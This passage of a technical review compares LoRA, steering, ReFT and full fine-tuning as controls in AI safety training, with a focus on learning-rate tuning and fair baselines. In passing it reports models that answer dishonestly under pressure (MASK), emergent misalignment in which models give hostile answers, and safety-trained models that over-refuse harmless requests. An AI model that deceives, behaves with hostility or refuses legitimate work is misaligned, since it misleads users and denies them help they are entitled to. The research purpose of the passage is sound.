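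These results only partly support the 2024 claim about parameters. DiReFT at rank 4 came within a point of the best LoRA score on the 8B model with about 40 times fewer parameters, but LoRA at rank 1 came within two points with 16 times fewer. Much of the apparent reduction comes from comparing ReFT with a LoRA adapter larger than the task required. A fair comparison of efficiency would use the smallest version of each method that reaches a given score.

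Small differences in these results may also be noise. In a reinforcement-learning experiment with the 8B model, LoRA scored 67.0% on GSM8K at rank 1, 53.5% at rank 8 and 64.7% at rank 32. Lack of capacity can't explain the drop at rank 8, since rank 1 has less capacity and scored higher. DiReFT's scores on programming problems were just as erratic, at 40.9%, 28.1% and 51.2% for the same ranks. Repeating the runs with different seeds would help more than further comparisons of parameter counts.

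The paper mainly proposes using adapters only while the model reads the prompt, which makes serving many users with different adapters faster. For DiReFT at rank 16 on the 8B model, this restriction lowered the score from 52.72 to 49.29. The original ReFT edited even fewer tokens, which may have hurt its performance on tasks like these.

### Steering for honesty

In a comparison closer to safety, steering beat a form of LoRA. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) used MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says it believes in a neutral setting with what it says under pressure to claim otherwise. The honesty score depends on whether the two answers agree, so a model can be mistaken and still count as honest.

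The team found a direction at each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. They then steered at every layer, with a strength that followed a bell curve:

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

where ℓ is the layer, μ is the layer with the strongest edit and σ is the width of the curve. Honesty rose from 20.8% to 38.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27.0% to 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On the same two models, the team trained LoRA adapters to build the honest-versus-dishonest difference into the weights. These adapters improved honesty too, but by less than the steering did.

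The tuning favoured steering. Góral and colleagues searched over μ and σ on a quarter of MASK, then reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. The main text describes no search over LoRA's rank, learning rate, layers or strength. The adapter may just have needed a larger learning rate or more training steps. The experiment shows that tuned steering can beat this LoRA recipe, not that it beats LoRA in general.

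The search was not very reliable either. A tuned version that steers at only one layer lowered honesty on Qwen-2.5-7B from 27.0% to 24.4%. On Mistral-7B, the same version did better than the bell curve, at 40.7% against 32.9%. If a tuned setting can do worse than no steering, a margin of a few points over LoRA may not hold on new prompts. The main comparison also measures only honesty, so it can't show whether steering had fewer side effects than LoRA.

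### Matching by size or by effect

A steering vector computed from averages has no trained parameters, so there is no parameter count to match with LoRA's. Researchers can instead match the size of the change inside the model, for example the average over tokens of

‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

or they can match the effect on behaviour and compare the costs. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, used both approaches to compare edits to SAE features with ordinary steering along one direction. Matching by effect asks how much each method disturbs the model to get the same behaviour. Matching by size asks how much behaviour each method changes for the same disturbance.

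The results show how easily a comparison can be unfair even when the total size of the edits is matched. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE edits looked more efficient than ordinary steering at the same total size, but the SAE method acted at one layer while the steering baseline spread its change over all of them. If a change is split equally over 40 layers, each gets a fortieth of it, which may be too little to have much effect at any layer.

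Luo and colleagues therefore added two stronger baselines. One steered only at the layer the SAE method used, and the other was also limited to the directions available to the chosen SAE features. Both beat the SAE method at every size they compared, so its original advantage came from the first baseline being spread across all layers. The SAE method kept a large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but only against that weaker all-layer baseline. It isn't clear whether the advantage would hold against the stronger ones.

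The study did not test LoRA, but a comparison with LoRA could go wrong in the same way. An adapter on every layer may look inefficient beside an edit at one layer, even if LoRA would do just as well when restricted to that layer. Góral and colleagues kept the total size of the edit fixed when they compared ways of distributing steering across layers, and found that a bell curve worked best, but they did not apply the same limit to LoRA.

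Matching by effect is usually more useful to a developer choosing a safety method, because the size of an internal change does not determine how much it harms the model's answers. The developer could adjust the steering strength and the adapter's scale until both methods reach the same ASR, then compare over-refusal and general ability. Matching by size is better suited to testing the scientific claim that a few meaningful activations control a behaviour, if both methods act in the same place.

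AxBench contains half of such a comparison, covering the steering methods but not LoRA. Wu and colleagues plotted how well each steering method expressed a concept against how well its answers stayed on topic, over the full range of steering strengths. At any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1 expressed the concept best. The team could have plotted LoRA too by scaling the trained adapter up and down, which would have required generating more answers but no more training.

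## LoRA against full fine-tuning in safety training

The comparisons so far have mostly used LoRA as a stand-in for ordinary training, but LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, limits how each matrix can change. If that limit protects a model's other abilities, it is harder for a new component to outperform LoRA on capability and perhaps easier on safety. Whether the component looks better than the control could then depend on whether the control was LoRA or full fine-tuning.

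### Reasoning models and the safety tax

Safety training often weakens a reasoning model's ability to reason, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* tests whether LoRA avoids this loss in three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The safety training data paired each harmful request with one line of thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. Full fine-tuning updated every weight for five passes over the data, while LoRA trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers for ten.

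The team measured safety on the 310 harmful requests of StrongREJECT, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They measured reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two programming tests, with eight answers per question, and plotted the scores for every pass. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but clearly worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe, with little change in their reasoning. The 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model a little on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly. Among the ranks tested on the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA.

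The two arms used the same learning rate, 0.00005, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. Two other safety studies, both discussed below, fully fine-tuned models of similar size at 0.000001 and 0.000003. The rate for full fine-tuning here was therefore 17 to 50 times higher, which may explain some of the lost reasoning. On the two smaller models, LoRA also made twice as many passes over the data with what appears to be half the batch size, which would give it about four times as many updates.

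Part of the tax also seems to come from refusals. The usual software for the programming tests begins the model's answer with a line announcing a Python script. The team removed this line, partly because it made the fully fine-tuned model write code when it would often have refused. A refusal scores zero even if the model could have solved the exercise. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers were refusals, so its reasoning scores mix lost ability with over-refusal. Evidence for an architectural gain needs to separate the two, because a gate that switches safety training off on harmless prompts could fix over-refusal without restoring lost ability.

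The safety test was also fairly easy. It used plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, so the similar safety scores don't show that a rank-1 adapter resists attacks as well as full fine-tuning does.

### Safety data alone, or mixed with general data

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* did test attacks. A Peking University team trained instruction-following models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. They used only this safety data for LoRA. For full fine-tuning, they tested both the safety data alone and a mix that added 12,000 general examples from OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. In the table, MT-Bench is a judge's score out of 10 for conversation, and the other columns are percentages.

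| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untouched | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full, safety and general data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untouched | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
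| Full, safety and general data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B, untouched | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| Full, safety and general data | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

With the same data, full fine-tuning made every model safer than LoRA did but reduced its ability much more. On Llama, LoRA's attack success rate (ASR) was only 0.4 points higher than full fine-tuning's, and the model kept nearly all its ability. On Qwen and Mistral, LoRA left an ASR of over 7% on these attacks, so it preserved their ability partly by improving their safety less.

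Some of the damage is a failure to answer rather than lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama's 9.34% and Mistral's 6.25% are far below that, which means the models often did not pick an option. The team read the outputs and found that these models frequently refused harmless requests. A model trained only on refusals can easily learn to refuse everything. Answer format also seems to play a part when scores rise, since Llama gained nine points on MMLU from the mixed data, and 12,000 general examples are unlikely to have taught it that much.

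The MATH-500 scores for Qwen are better evidence for LoRA. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's score by about ten points with or without the general data, while LoRA lowered it by one. A general tendency to refuse should have faded once three quarters of the training examples were ordinary requests, so something else must have hurt Qwen's mathematics. It may have learned a worse way of setting out its working from GPT-4's answers.

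The paper concludes that LoRA on safety data beats full fine-tuning on a carefully balanced mixture. But that comparison changes the data as well as the training method. Safety examples make up only a quarter of the mixture, which could explain why ASR on WildJailbreak rose to 15% or more. The paper has no LoRA arm trained on the same mixture. *CLEAR* suggests what might happen in one, because its LoRA arm trained on harmless answers as well as refusals. In that study, LoRA and full fine-tuning each lost between 8.3 and 8.7 points on GSM8K on both models. LoRA's advantage in preserving capability may therefore depend on training it only on refusals.

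A test of repeated safety training has a similar problem. Each round added one of three groups of attacks. After the third round, Llama with LoRA had a WildJailbreak ASR of 1.50% and an MMLU score of 53.70, compared with 8.65% and 44.65 for full fine-tuning. But the LoRA model was trained to imitate safe responses, while the fully fine-tuned model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, so the difference in results could come from either LoRA or the training objective.

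With DPO on the safety data, LoRA produced a less safe model than full fine-tuning. On Qwen, LoRA reduced the WildJailbreak ASR only to 29.40%, while full fine-tuning reduced it to 15.95%. Full fine-tuning lost 4.8 points on MATH-500 and LoRA lost none, so LoRA again changed the model less. LoRA alone would have been a rather weak safety control for a team testing a new component with DPO.

### The same data and separate learning rates

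Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, gave both arms the same data and chose a learning rate for each. Their method tries to stop a model from depending on a single internal signal for refusal, since jailbreaks often work by suppressing that signal. It finds a direction in the hidden states that triggers refusal, removes it while the model reads harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse without it. The next round finds another direction and removes both. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, each hidden state h becomes

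h′ = h − QQᵀh

The team ran ten rounds with 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts. A second loss kept the model's predictions on the harmless prompts close to the original model's.

In a comparison on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, rank-128 LoRA on all the linear layers trained about 5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. LoRA came within about 0.6 points of full fine-tuning on both attack success rate, averaged over four attacks, and general accuracy. The LoRA models also answered more harmless prompts, 97.2% against 95.2% on Llama and 94.4% against 86.1% on Gemma.

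That last gain depends on only a few prompts. The rates for full fine-tuning match a simple average of two test sets, one with 50 prompts from XSTest and one with 1,000 everyday instructions. Gemma already answered 96.2% of the everyday instructions after full fine-tuning, so most of LoRA's 8.3-point gain must come from XSTest, where it amounts to about eight prompts. The gain on Llama could amount to as few as two prompts.

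The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the size of the gap:

| | *LoRA is All You Need* | *Decoupling Safety* | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 in the main analyses | 128 |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Full fine-tuning learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| Harmless training data | None | Only in one full fine-tuning arm | Both arms |
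| General ability | LoRA clearly better | LoRA better in most comparisons | About equal |

The learning rate can't be the whole explanation. *Decoupling Safety* used the lowest rate for full fine-tuning, and its Llama and Mistral models still collapsed on MMLU when trained only on refusals. The near-tie in the third column is probably due in large part to the harmless prompts and the loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on them. When the training itself protects general ability, LoRA's limit adds less protection.

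Coalson and Hong also trained each model on its own answers to the harmless prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, using fixed answers from another source instead led to a higher attack success rate (ASR) and more over-refusal, though general accuracy hardly changed. Their accuracy tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about reading and common sense, so they could have missed a loss like Qwen's in long mathematical working.

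### Learning less or learning differently

LoRA might preserve more of the original model than full fine-tuning does because it learns less. If so, full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or shorter training would give the same result. Alternatively, LoRA might learn just as much while disturbing less of the model. Researchers can test these explanations by comparing the methods at equal levels of safety, over a range of learning rates and training lengths. LoRA should still preserve more in that comparison only if the second explanation is right.

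*Decoupling Safety* measured how much training changed each weight matrix by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, so it did not preserve ability by changing them less. But compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA changed the model's hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, which is what one would want from safety training.

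The team's explanation is that LoRA makes its changes in directions the model barely uses. The team compared the leading input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, the update has almost no effect on inputs along the original matrix's leading directions.

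However, low similarity is expected by chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. With eight leading directions on each side, even the highest of the 64 similarities would usually be about 0.04. An update unrelated to the original matrix would therefore pass this test. The test also covers only the eight strongest of the matrix's thousands of directions, and an ability could depend on the others.

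*LoRA is All You Need* comes closer to testing why LoRA preserves ability. The team removed the parts of the 14B model's trained LoRA updates that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This made the model less safe until the team scaled the updates up again. The trade-off between safety and reasoning then improved on AIME, GPQA and one of the two programming tests but worsened slightly on the other. If overlap caused the remaining loss of reasoning, removing it should have helped on every test. Overlap may matter, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason.

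The same paper offers a mathematical account. It models the old ability and the safety task as two linear maps that use separate parts of the input. The loss on the old task after LoRA training is at most about

C(r − r_s)/D

where r is LoRA's rank and r_s is the rank the safety task needs, with r at least r_s. D measures how many directions the old ability is spread over, and C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely. Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the team uses rank 8. If D is 118.5, the loss is at most 6% of C, and if D is 15.5, the limit rises to 45%. Complex abilities such as reasoning presumably have a high D, so they should survive an adapter that is larger than necessary. In this model, full fine-tuning forgets the old task entirely.

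That last result depends on training forever. The safety data contains a little noise in the parts of the input that the old task uses, and this noise slowly pushes the old weights towards zero. LoRA has too few directions to erase them all. But even in the paper's own model, full fine-tuning could learn safety and keep the old ability if training stopped early. If the signal in the safety data is ten times as strong as the noise, the old weights decay 100 times more slowly than the new ones are learned. By the time the new weights are within 1% of their target, the old ones have shrunk by less than 5%, and the loss on the old task is about 0.2% of C.

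The theory also predicts that LoRA should do worse when the ability being preserved is simple. The team found no good trade-off with LoRA on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special reasoning training, and took this as support for the theory. But *Decoupling Safety* got good results from LoRA on four larger models of the same general kind. The size of the small model or the training settings may explain LoRA's failure there just as well.

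### What happens when the learning rate varies

The idea that LoRA forgets less became widespread after Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) published *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics and found that LoRA usually learned less of the new subject than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's earlier abilities. They compared the methods at the learning rate that was best for learning the new subject.

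Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems with four learning rates for full fine-tuning and four for LoRA at each of three ranks. They saved the model at intervals and plotted how much each version had learned against how much it had forgotten. Full fine-tuning could learn as much as LoRA, or more, while forgetting less.

They ran a more detailed test on a 123-million-parameter model they had pretrained themselves. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the 2024 result. The two papers' measurements therefore agree. LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when each uses its best learning rate for the new task, but lowering the rate can also reduce forgetting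 in full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning had this advantage only when it used the same optimiser (the rule for turning the training signal into weight changes) as pretraining. Llama-2 was pretrained with AdamW, which most safety teams use. With a different optimiser, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting.

It is unclear whether the finding carries over to safety. Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics, which requires a model to learn much more than refusal does. In their experiments with the small model, larger LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off, whereas rank 1 was enough for refusals on the 14B reasoning model. LoRA could have a real advantage on a task as simple as refusal. But none of the three safety studies reports such a curve for full fine-tuning over several learning rates, so they don't show that LoRA learns differently. A learning-rate sweep on the data from *Decoupling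 Safety* would be a good place to start, because LoRA looked strongest there.

### Intruder dimensions

Even if the two methods had identical scores, they might have found different solutions. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. One can write any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v, produces one output direction u, and has a strength σ. After full fine-tuning, the strongest parts usually still resembled those of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest parts had output directions unlike any in the original, which the paper calls intruder dimensions.

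LoRA's low rank makes strong new directions in the weight matrix likely. If a change of total size F is spread evenly over n directions, each gets F/√n, whereas a rank-1 adapter puts all of F into one. In full fine-tuning of the 14B reasoning model, the changes to most layers had an effective rank between about 40 and 100, which means the strongest direction had only a sixth to a tenth of F. For the same total change, the adapter's single direction is six to ten times as strong and can easily rank among the strongest in the matrix.

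Shuttleworth and colleagues then reduced the strength of the intruder dimensions after training. The models recovered much of what they had forgotten and lost little of the new task. *Decoupling Safety* also found that LoRA adds directions unlike the original ones, but it treats them as the reason LoRA preserves ability, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues found that such directions cause forgetting. The papers measured different sides of the matrices and trained on different tasks, so both sets of measurements can be right, but a direction can't be assumed harmless just because it is new.

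A LoRA control and a model with the new component could have equal ASR and over-refusal when tested, yet respond very differently to later fine-tuning. LoRA models with many intruder dimensions forgot more when they were trained on further tasks in sequence. If a team claims that its component makes safety last, it should fine-tune every arm again on an ordinary task and repeat the safety tests.

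### Rank and emergent misalignment

LoRA rank can also change which behaviour a model learns. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The AI safety research organisation FAR AI found that this misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks.

The peak in misalignment at middle ranks suggests that adapters of different sizes generalise differently from the same examples. If rank controlled only how strongly a model learned, misalignment should rise with rank and then level off. One guess is that a very small adapter cannot learn the behaviour well, while a large one has room to learn the narrow task without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. The peak could also come from the learning rate, if one rate suits the middle ranks better than the others,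 or from chance variation between runs, which may also explain LoRA's erratic scores across ranks in *PreFT*.

If emergent misalignment peaks at a particular LoRA rank, a control run at only one rank could be misleading. Suppose a team finds that its component causes less emergent misalignment than a rank-32 adapter. The component may be safer, or rank 32 may be near the peak. Running the control at a low, a middle and a high rank would help distinguish these explanations, and full fine-tuning would show the result without a rank limit.

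### When the control should include full fine-tuning

A component that beats LoRA may still do no better than full fine-tuning. In the DPO experiments on Qwen, for example, a hypothetical component that reduced the WildJailbreak ASR to 20% would beat LoRA by more than nine points, but full fine-tuning on the same data reached 15.95%. The component might still be preferable, because full fine-tuning reduced the model's mathematical ability, but readers could judge this only if they had the results for both controls.

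Full fine-tuning is most useful as a control when LoRA leaves much room for improvement, as it did there. It is also the natural control when the new method trains the backbone's own weights, because a LoRA control would differ from the method in how much of the model could change. A team that claims a better balance between safety and ability also needs this control, because Liu and colleagues found that well-tuned full fine-tuning can achieve a better balance than LoRA. A single run at a learning rate taken from another setup isn't enough, since it could easily make full fine-tuning look more damaging than it is and the new component look better by comparison.

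A full fine-tuning control adds less if the LoRA control already has an attack success rate (ASR) near zero and has lost no ability, because any method then has little left to gain on those tests. A developer who can only deploy adapters may not need it either. If a model is too large to fine-tune in full, a team could run both controls on a smaller model from the same family and check whether they differ. The team should also try more than one training objective. On Qwen, LoRA had an ASR of 7.80% when trained to imitate safe responses and 29.40% when trained with DPO on the same jailbreak prompts. That difference is larger than the one between LoRA and full fine-tuning under either objective.

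## The re-tuning of LoRA variants against plain LoRA

The learning rate can matter as much as the training objective, and a badly chosen learning rate for LoRA can make almost any new method appear to beat it. The clearest evidence comes from modified versions of LoRA, many of which have large reported gains over the original. The reported gains were about 10% in GSM8K accuracy for PiSSA and 37.2% on commonsense reasoning for DoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee and colleagues retested nine variants with a separate learning-rate search for each and found that plain LoRA did about as well as any of them.

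### How earlier papers tuned their LoRA control

Lee and colleagues first checked how 64 earlier papers had tuned plain LoRA as a baseline. They counted the learning rate or batch size (the number of examples per update) as tuned if a paper tried at least three values on LoRA, and the rank as tuned if it compared the new method with LoRA at two or more ranks. By this standard, 46 of the 64 papers used a fixed learning rate. Only two tuned the batch size, and only one of those also tuned the learning rate and rank. They did not count tuning on older, non-generative models, so a few of these papers did more tuning than these counts show.

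LoRA-GA is a variant that uses the model's first training gradients to choose the adapter's starting values. The experiments in its paper used two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00005, and could easily have missed the range where plain LoRA works best. When Lee and colleagues trained plain LoRA on Llama-2-7B, the model used in the LoRA-GA paper, the best learning rate was never below 0.00011. The two papers may have scaled their adapters differently, so the rates aren't perfectly comparable.

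### The variants and the search

Five of the nine variants change only the starting values of A and B. PiSSA splits W into the same simple parts that researchers use to find intruder dimensions, puts the r strongest parts into B₀A₀, and freezes the rest:

W′ = (W − B₀A₀) + BA

Training starts with BA equal to B₀A₀, so the model is unchanged at first, as with plain LoRA. But the trainable matrices already contain the strongest parts of W, whereas plain LoRA starts B at zero. Three other variants change the form of the update. DoRA, for example, trains the length and direction of each column of the weight matrix separately. The ninth, LoFT, adjusts the optimiser so that its steps resemble those of full fine-tuning.

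The team fine-tuned pretrained models on 100,000 mathematics problems or 104,000 programming examples, with adapters on all linear layers. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten and compared each method at its best one. The table gives the results at rank 128 and the gap between the best and worst methods in percentage points.

| Model and task | Methods | Learning rates tried | Runs per setting | Gap |
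|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 10 | 0.000002 to 0.002 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 0.000011 to 0.0063 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 0.00002 to 0.0036 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, programming | 5 | 0.00002 to 0.0036 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 5 | 0.00002 to 0.002 | 1 | 1.81 |

The two largest gaps come from single runs, so they may be partly due to chance. On the Llama-2-7B programming task, plain LoRA came last of the five methods with 128 examples per update. With 16 per update, it came third, and its best score rose from 36.68 to 37.55.

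Which method scored higher also depended on the rank. On Gemma, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, but was slightly ahead at 128 and 256. A paper that tested only one rank could therefore have reported either a small gain or a small loss. The largest gap was 2.15 points, for programming at rank 4.

The peaks seem to come from the same test scores that the paper reports, which makes them all slightly too high. This shouldn't favour any method much, because each had the same search. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, a variant they did not test. Its own paper reported a lead of about 2% after a full learning-rate search. So some variants may be real improvements, but the gains are much smaller than many papers claimed.

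### How one learning rate can make either method win

The full results for Qwen3-0.6B show how much a comparison at a single learning rate can mislead. These are mathematics scores at rank 128, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 21.48 | 38.13 | 36.84 |
| 0.0000063 | 31.94 | 48.11 | 39.29 |
| 0.00002 | 48.37 | 49.43 | 48.09 |
| 0.000063 | 49.27 | 48.44 | 49.25 |
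| 0.0002 | 49.60 | 43.84 | 49.33 |
| 0.00063 | 47.08 | 34.37 | 46.92 |
| 0.002 | 1.27 | 17.35 | 10.14 |

PiSSA leads by 16 points at a learning rate of 0.0000063, and plain LoRA leads by almost 13 at 0.00063. At 0.002, PiSSA is 16 points ahead again because plain LoRA has collapsed. When each method uses its best learning rate, the difference is 0.17 points.

DoRA is the closest of the three to an architectural change, since it alters the computation during training. It stays within 0.4 points of plain LoRA at learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.00063. At the lowest rate, which is below that range, it beats plain LoRA by 15 points, and that result alone would look like strong evidence for the new design.

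The same thing happened on a larger model. On Llama-2-7B with 128 examples per update, PiSSA scored 29.84 and plain LoRA 22.69 at a learning rate of 0.00002, but across all the rates tested, PiSSA's best score was 35.31 and LoRA's was 35.66. A gain of seven points can therefore come entirely from the choice of learning rate. A comparison at one rate can't rule out that PiSSA's original gain arose this way, though these results don't prove that it did.

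### Why the best rate differs

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its loss is

L = ½λθ²

where λ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. Training with learning rate η changes θ to

θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

At η = 1/λ, one step reaches the minimum. Above 2/λ, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started, so training diverges. A real model has many directions with different curvatures but usually one learning rate, so the direction with the largest curvature limits how high the rate can go. If a new method makes that curvature ten times larger, its best rate should be about ten times lower.

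Lee and colleagues measured the largest curvature at the start of training for the five variants with different starting values. The figures below are for one type of attention matrix in Qwen3-0.6B.

| Variant | Starting values | Curvature, relative to plain LoRA | How many times lower its best rate was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | Both matrices random | About 2 | 1.8 |
| MiLoRA | Weakest parts of W | About 2 | 3.2 |
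| PiSSA | Strongest parts of W | About 10 | 10 |
| OLoRA | Another decomposition of W | Up to 100 | 18.2 |
| LoRA-GA | First training gradients | Up to 100 | 18.2 |

Variants with higher curvature needed lower learning rates, but the relationship is far from exact for OLoRA and LoRA-GA. One reason may be that the simple formula describes plain gradient descent, while the team trained with AdamW. They also measured curvature only at the start of training. Initial curvature can't explain why DoRA learned so much faster than LoRA at the lowest learning rate if the two start with the same curvature, as the paper suggests they may.

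The starting values also explain more intuitively why a low learning rate is enough for PiSSA but too low for plain LoRA. If training changes B by a small amount δB, the weights change by δB·A. If it changes A by δA, they change by B·δA, which is zero in plain LoRA's first step because B starts at zero. PiSSA fills both matrices with the strongest parts of W, so a step of the same size should change the model more than in plain LoRA.

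### Twenty variants on a larger model

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 20 variants in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 math problems at rank 8 and tried eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.82%. At 0.0001, plain LoRA reached 75.51%. The best variant, LoRA+, which gives A and B different learning rates, reached 75.59%, a lead of about one problem out of 1,319.

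The team ran each setting with only one seed, so some of the 20 methods will have had lucky runs. The best of them should therefore look better than it is, which makes a lead of 0.08 points even less impressive. On programming, only two variants beat plain LoRA, both narrowly.

He et al. attribute LoRA-GA's early lead to its first gradients, which are about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, which cancels most of the difference. LoRA-GA's larger starting matrices probably matter more, since they make each step change the model's weights by a larger amount.

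A shared setting can also make the new method look worse than it is. Turning on dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the adapter's input during training, hardly affected most of the methods but cut LoRA-GA's score from 72.02% to 51.33%. LoRA-GA calculates its starting values without dropout, so they don't suit training that uses it.

### Settings that can cripple a LoRA control

Thinking Machines studied when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. It trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data at ranks from 1 to 512, with a learning-rate search for every condition. It mostly measured how well the models predicted the text, which is less noisy than scoring their answers.

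The rule that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning comes from tests on 14 models, where the fitted ratio was 9.8. How much LoRA's score drops at a tenth of its best rate varies widely. In Lee and colleagues' rank-128 results, the drop was 1.2 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 7.9 points for Llama-2-7B with 128 examples per update.

In runs of under about 100 updates, the best learning rate for LoRA may be nearer 15 times that for full fine-tuning, because LoRA learns slowly while the B matrix is still small. Thinking Machines describes this figure as anecdotal, but it matters for judging *Safin-1*, whose adapter trained for only 37 updates at 30 times the rate of the earlier full fine-tuning. That rate was about twice as high as expected if the short-run figure is right, rather than three times as high, as the usual ratio of 10 would imply.

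The best learning rate for LoRA is not always ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the two rates are the same in one common setup. A team can use the tenfold rule to choose a starting point, but it still needs to search for the best rate.

LoRA's weight update BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from a column of B and the matching row of A. After the first training step, each piece has changed by the same amount on average. Multiplying BA by α/r with α fixed turns the sum into an average, so the first change to the model doesn't depend on the rank. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and found that the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

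Many teams instead raise α along with the rank, which makes the sum grow. Lee and colleagues set α = r and trained Llama-2-7B with 128 examples per update. Rank 32 reached its best mathematics score, 34.62, at a learning rate of 0.0011. Rank 128 scored zero at that learning rate but reached 35.66 at 0.00063. A team that raised the rank to match a new component's parameter count but kept the same learning rate could therefore make its LoRA control fail. In *S0 Tuning*, Young's LoRA control got much worse when its rank went from 24 to 64 at the same learning rate. If α rose with the rank, that could partly explain the drop.

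Plain LoRA and a variant can train differently even at the same rank and learning rate, because the multiplier on the update (α divided by the rank) may differ. MiLoRA's paper used a multiplier of 2 for plain LoRA and 1 for its own method. A learning rate therefore means little unless the paper also gives α and the rank.

Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines found that this works less well than adapting only the MLPs, even with about the same number of parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 MLP adapter with about 240 million parameters learned better than a rank-256 attention adapter with about 250 million. Adding attention to the MLP adapter brought no further benefit. The result also held for a mixture-of-experts model, for a small dataset and for reinforcement learning.

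This is probably because the layers with the most parameters most influence what a short training run can change. The LoRA controls for Focus therefore look even weaker, since they seem to have adapted only attention.

Low-rank adapters at first learned as fast as high-rank ones, then slowed down, with the lowest ranks slowing first. Thinking Machines attributes this to the adapters running out of capacity for the data. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token.

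By these figures, a thousand safe responses of 500 tokens each contain at most 500,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model can store roughly 6 million. Rank should therefore rarely limit safety training on so little data. *CLEAR* used about 260,000 examples, which at 200 tokens each would contain up to 52 million bits. A rank-8 adapter on all the matrices could store roughly 40 to 50 million, so capacity might matter there. But refusals are repetitive, and a model can learn to refuse without memorising them, so the capacity needed is probably much lower.

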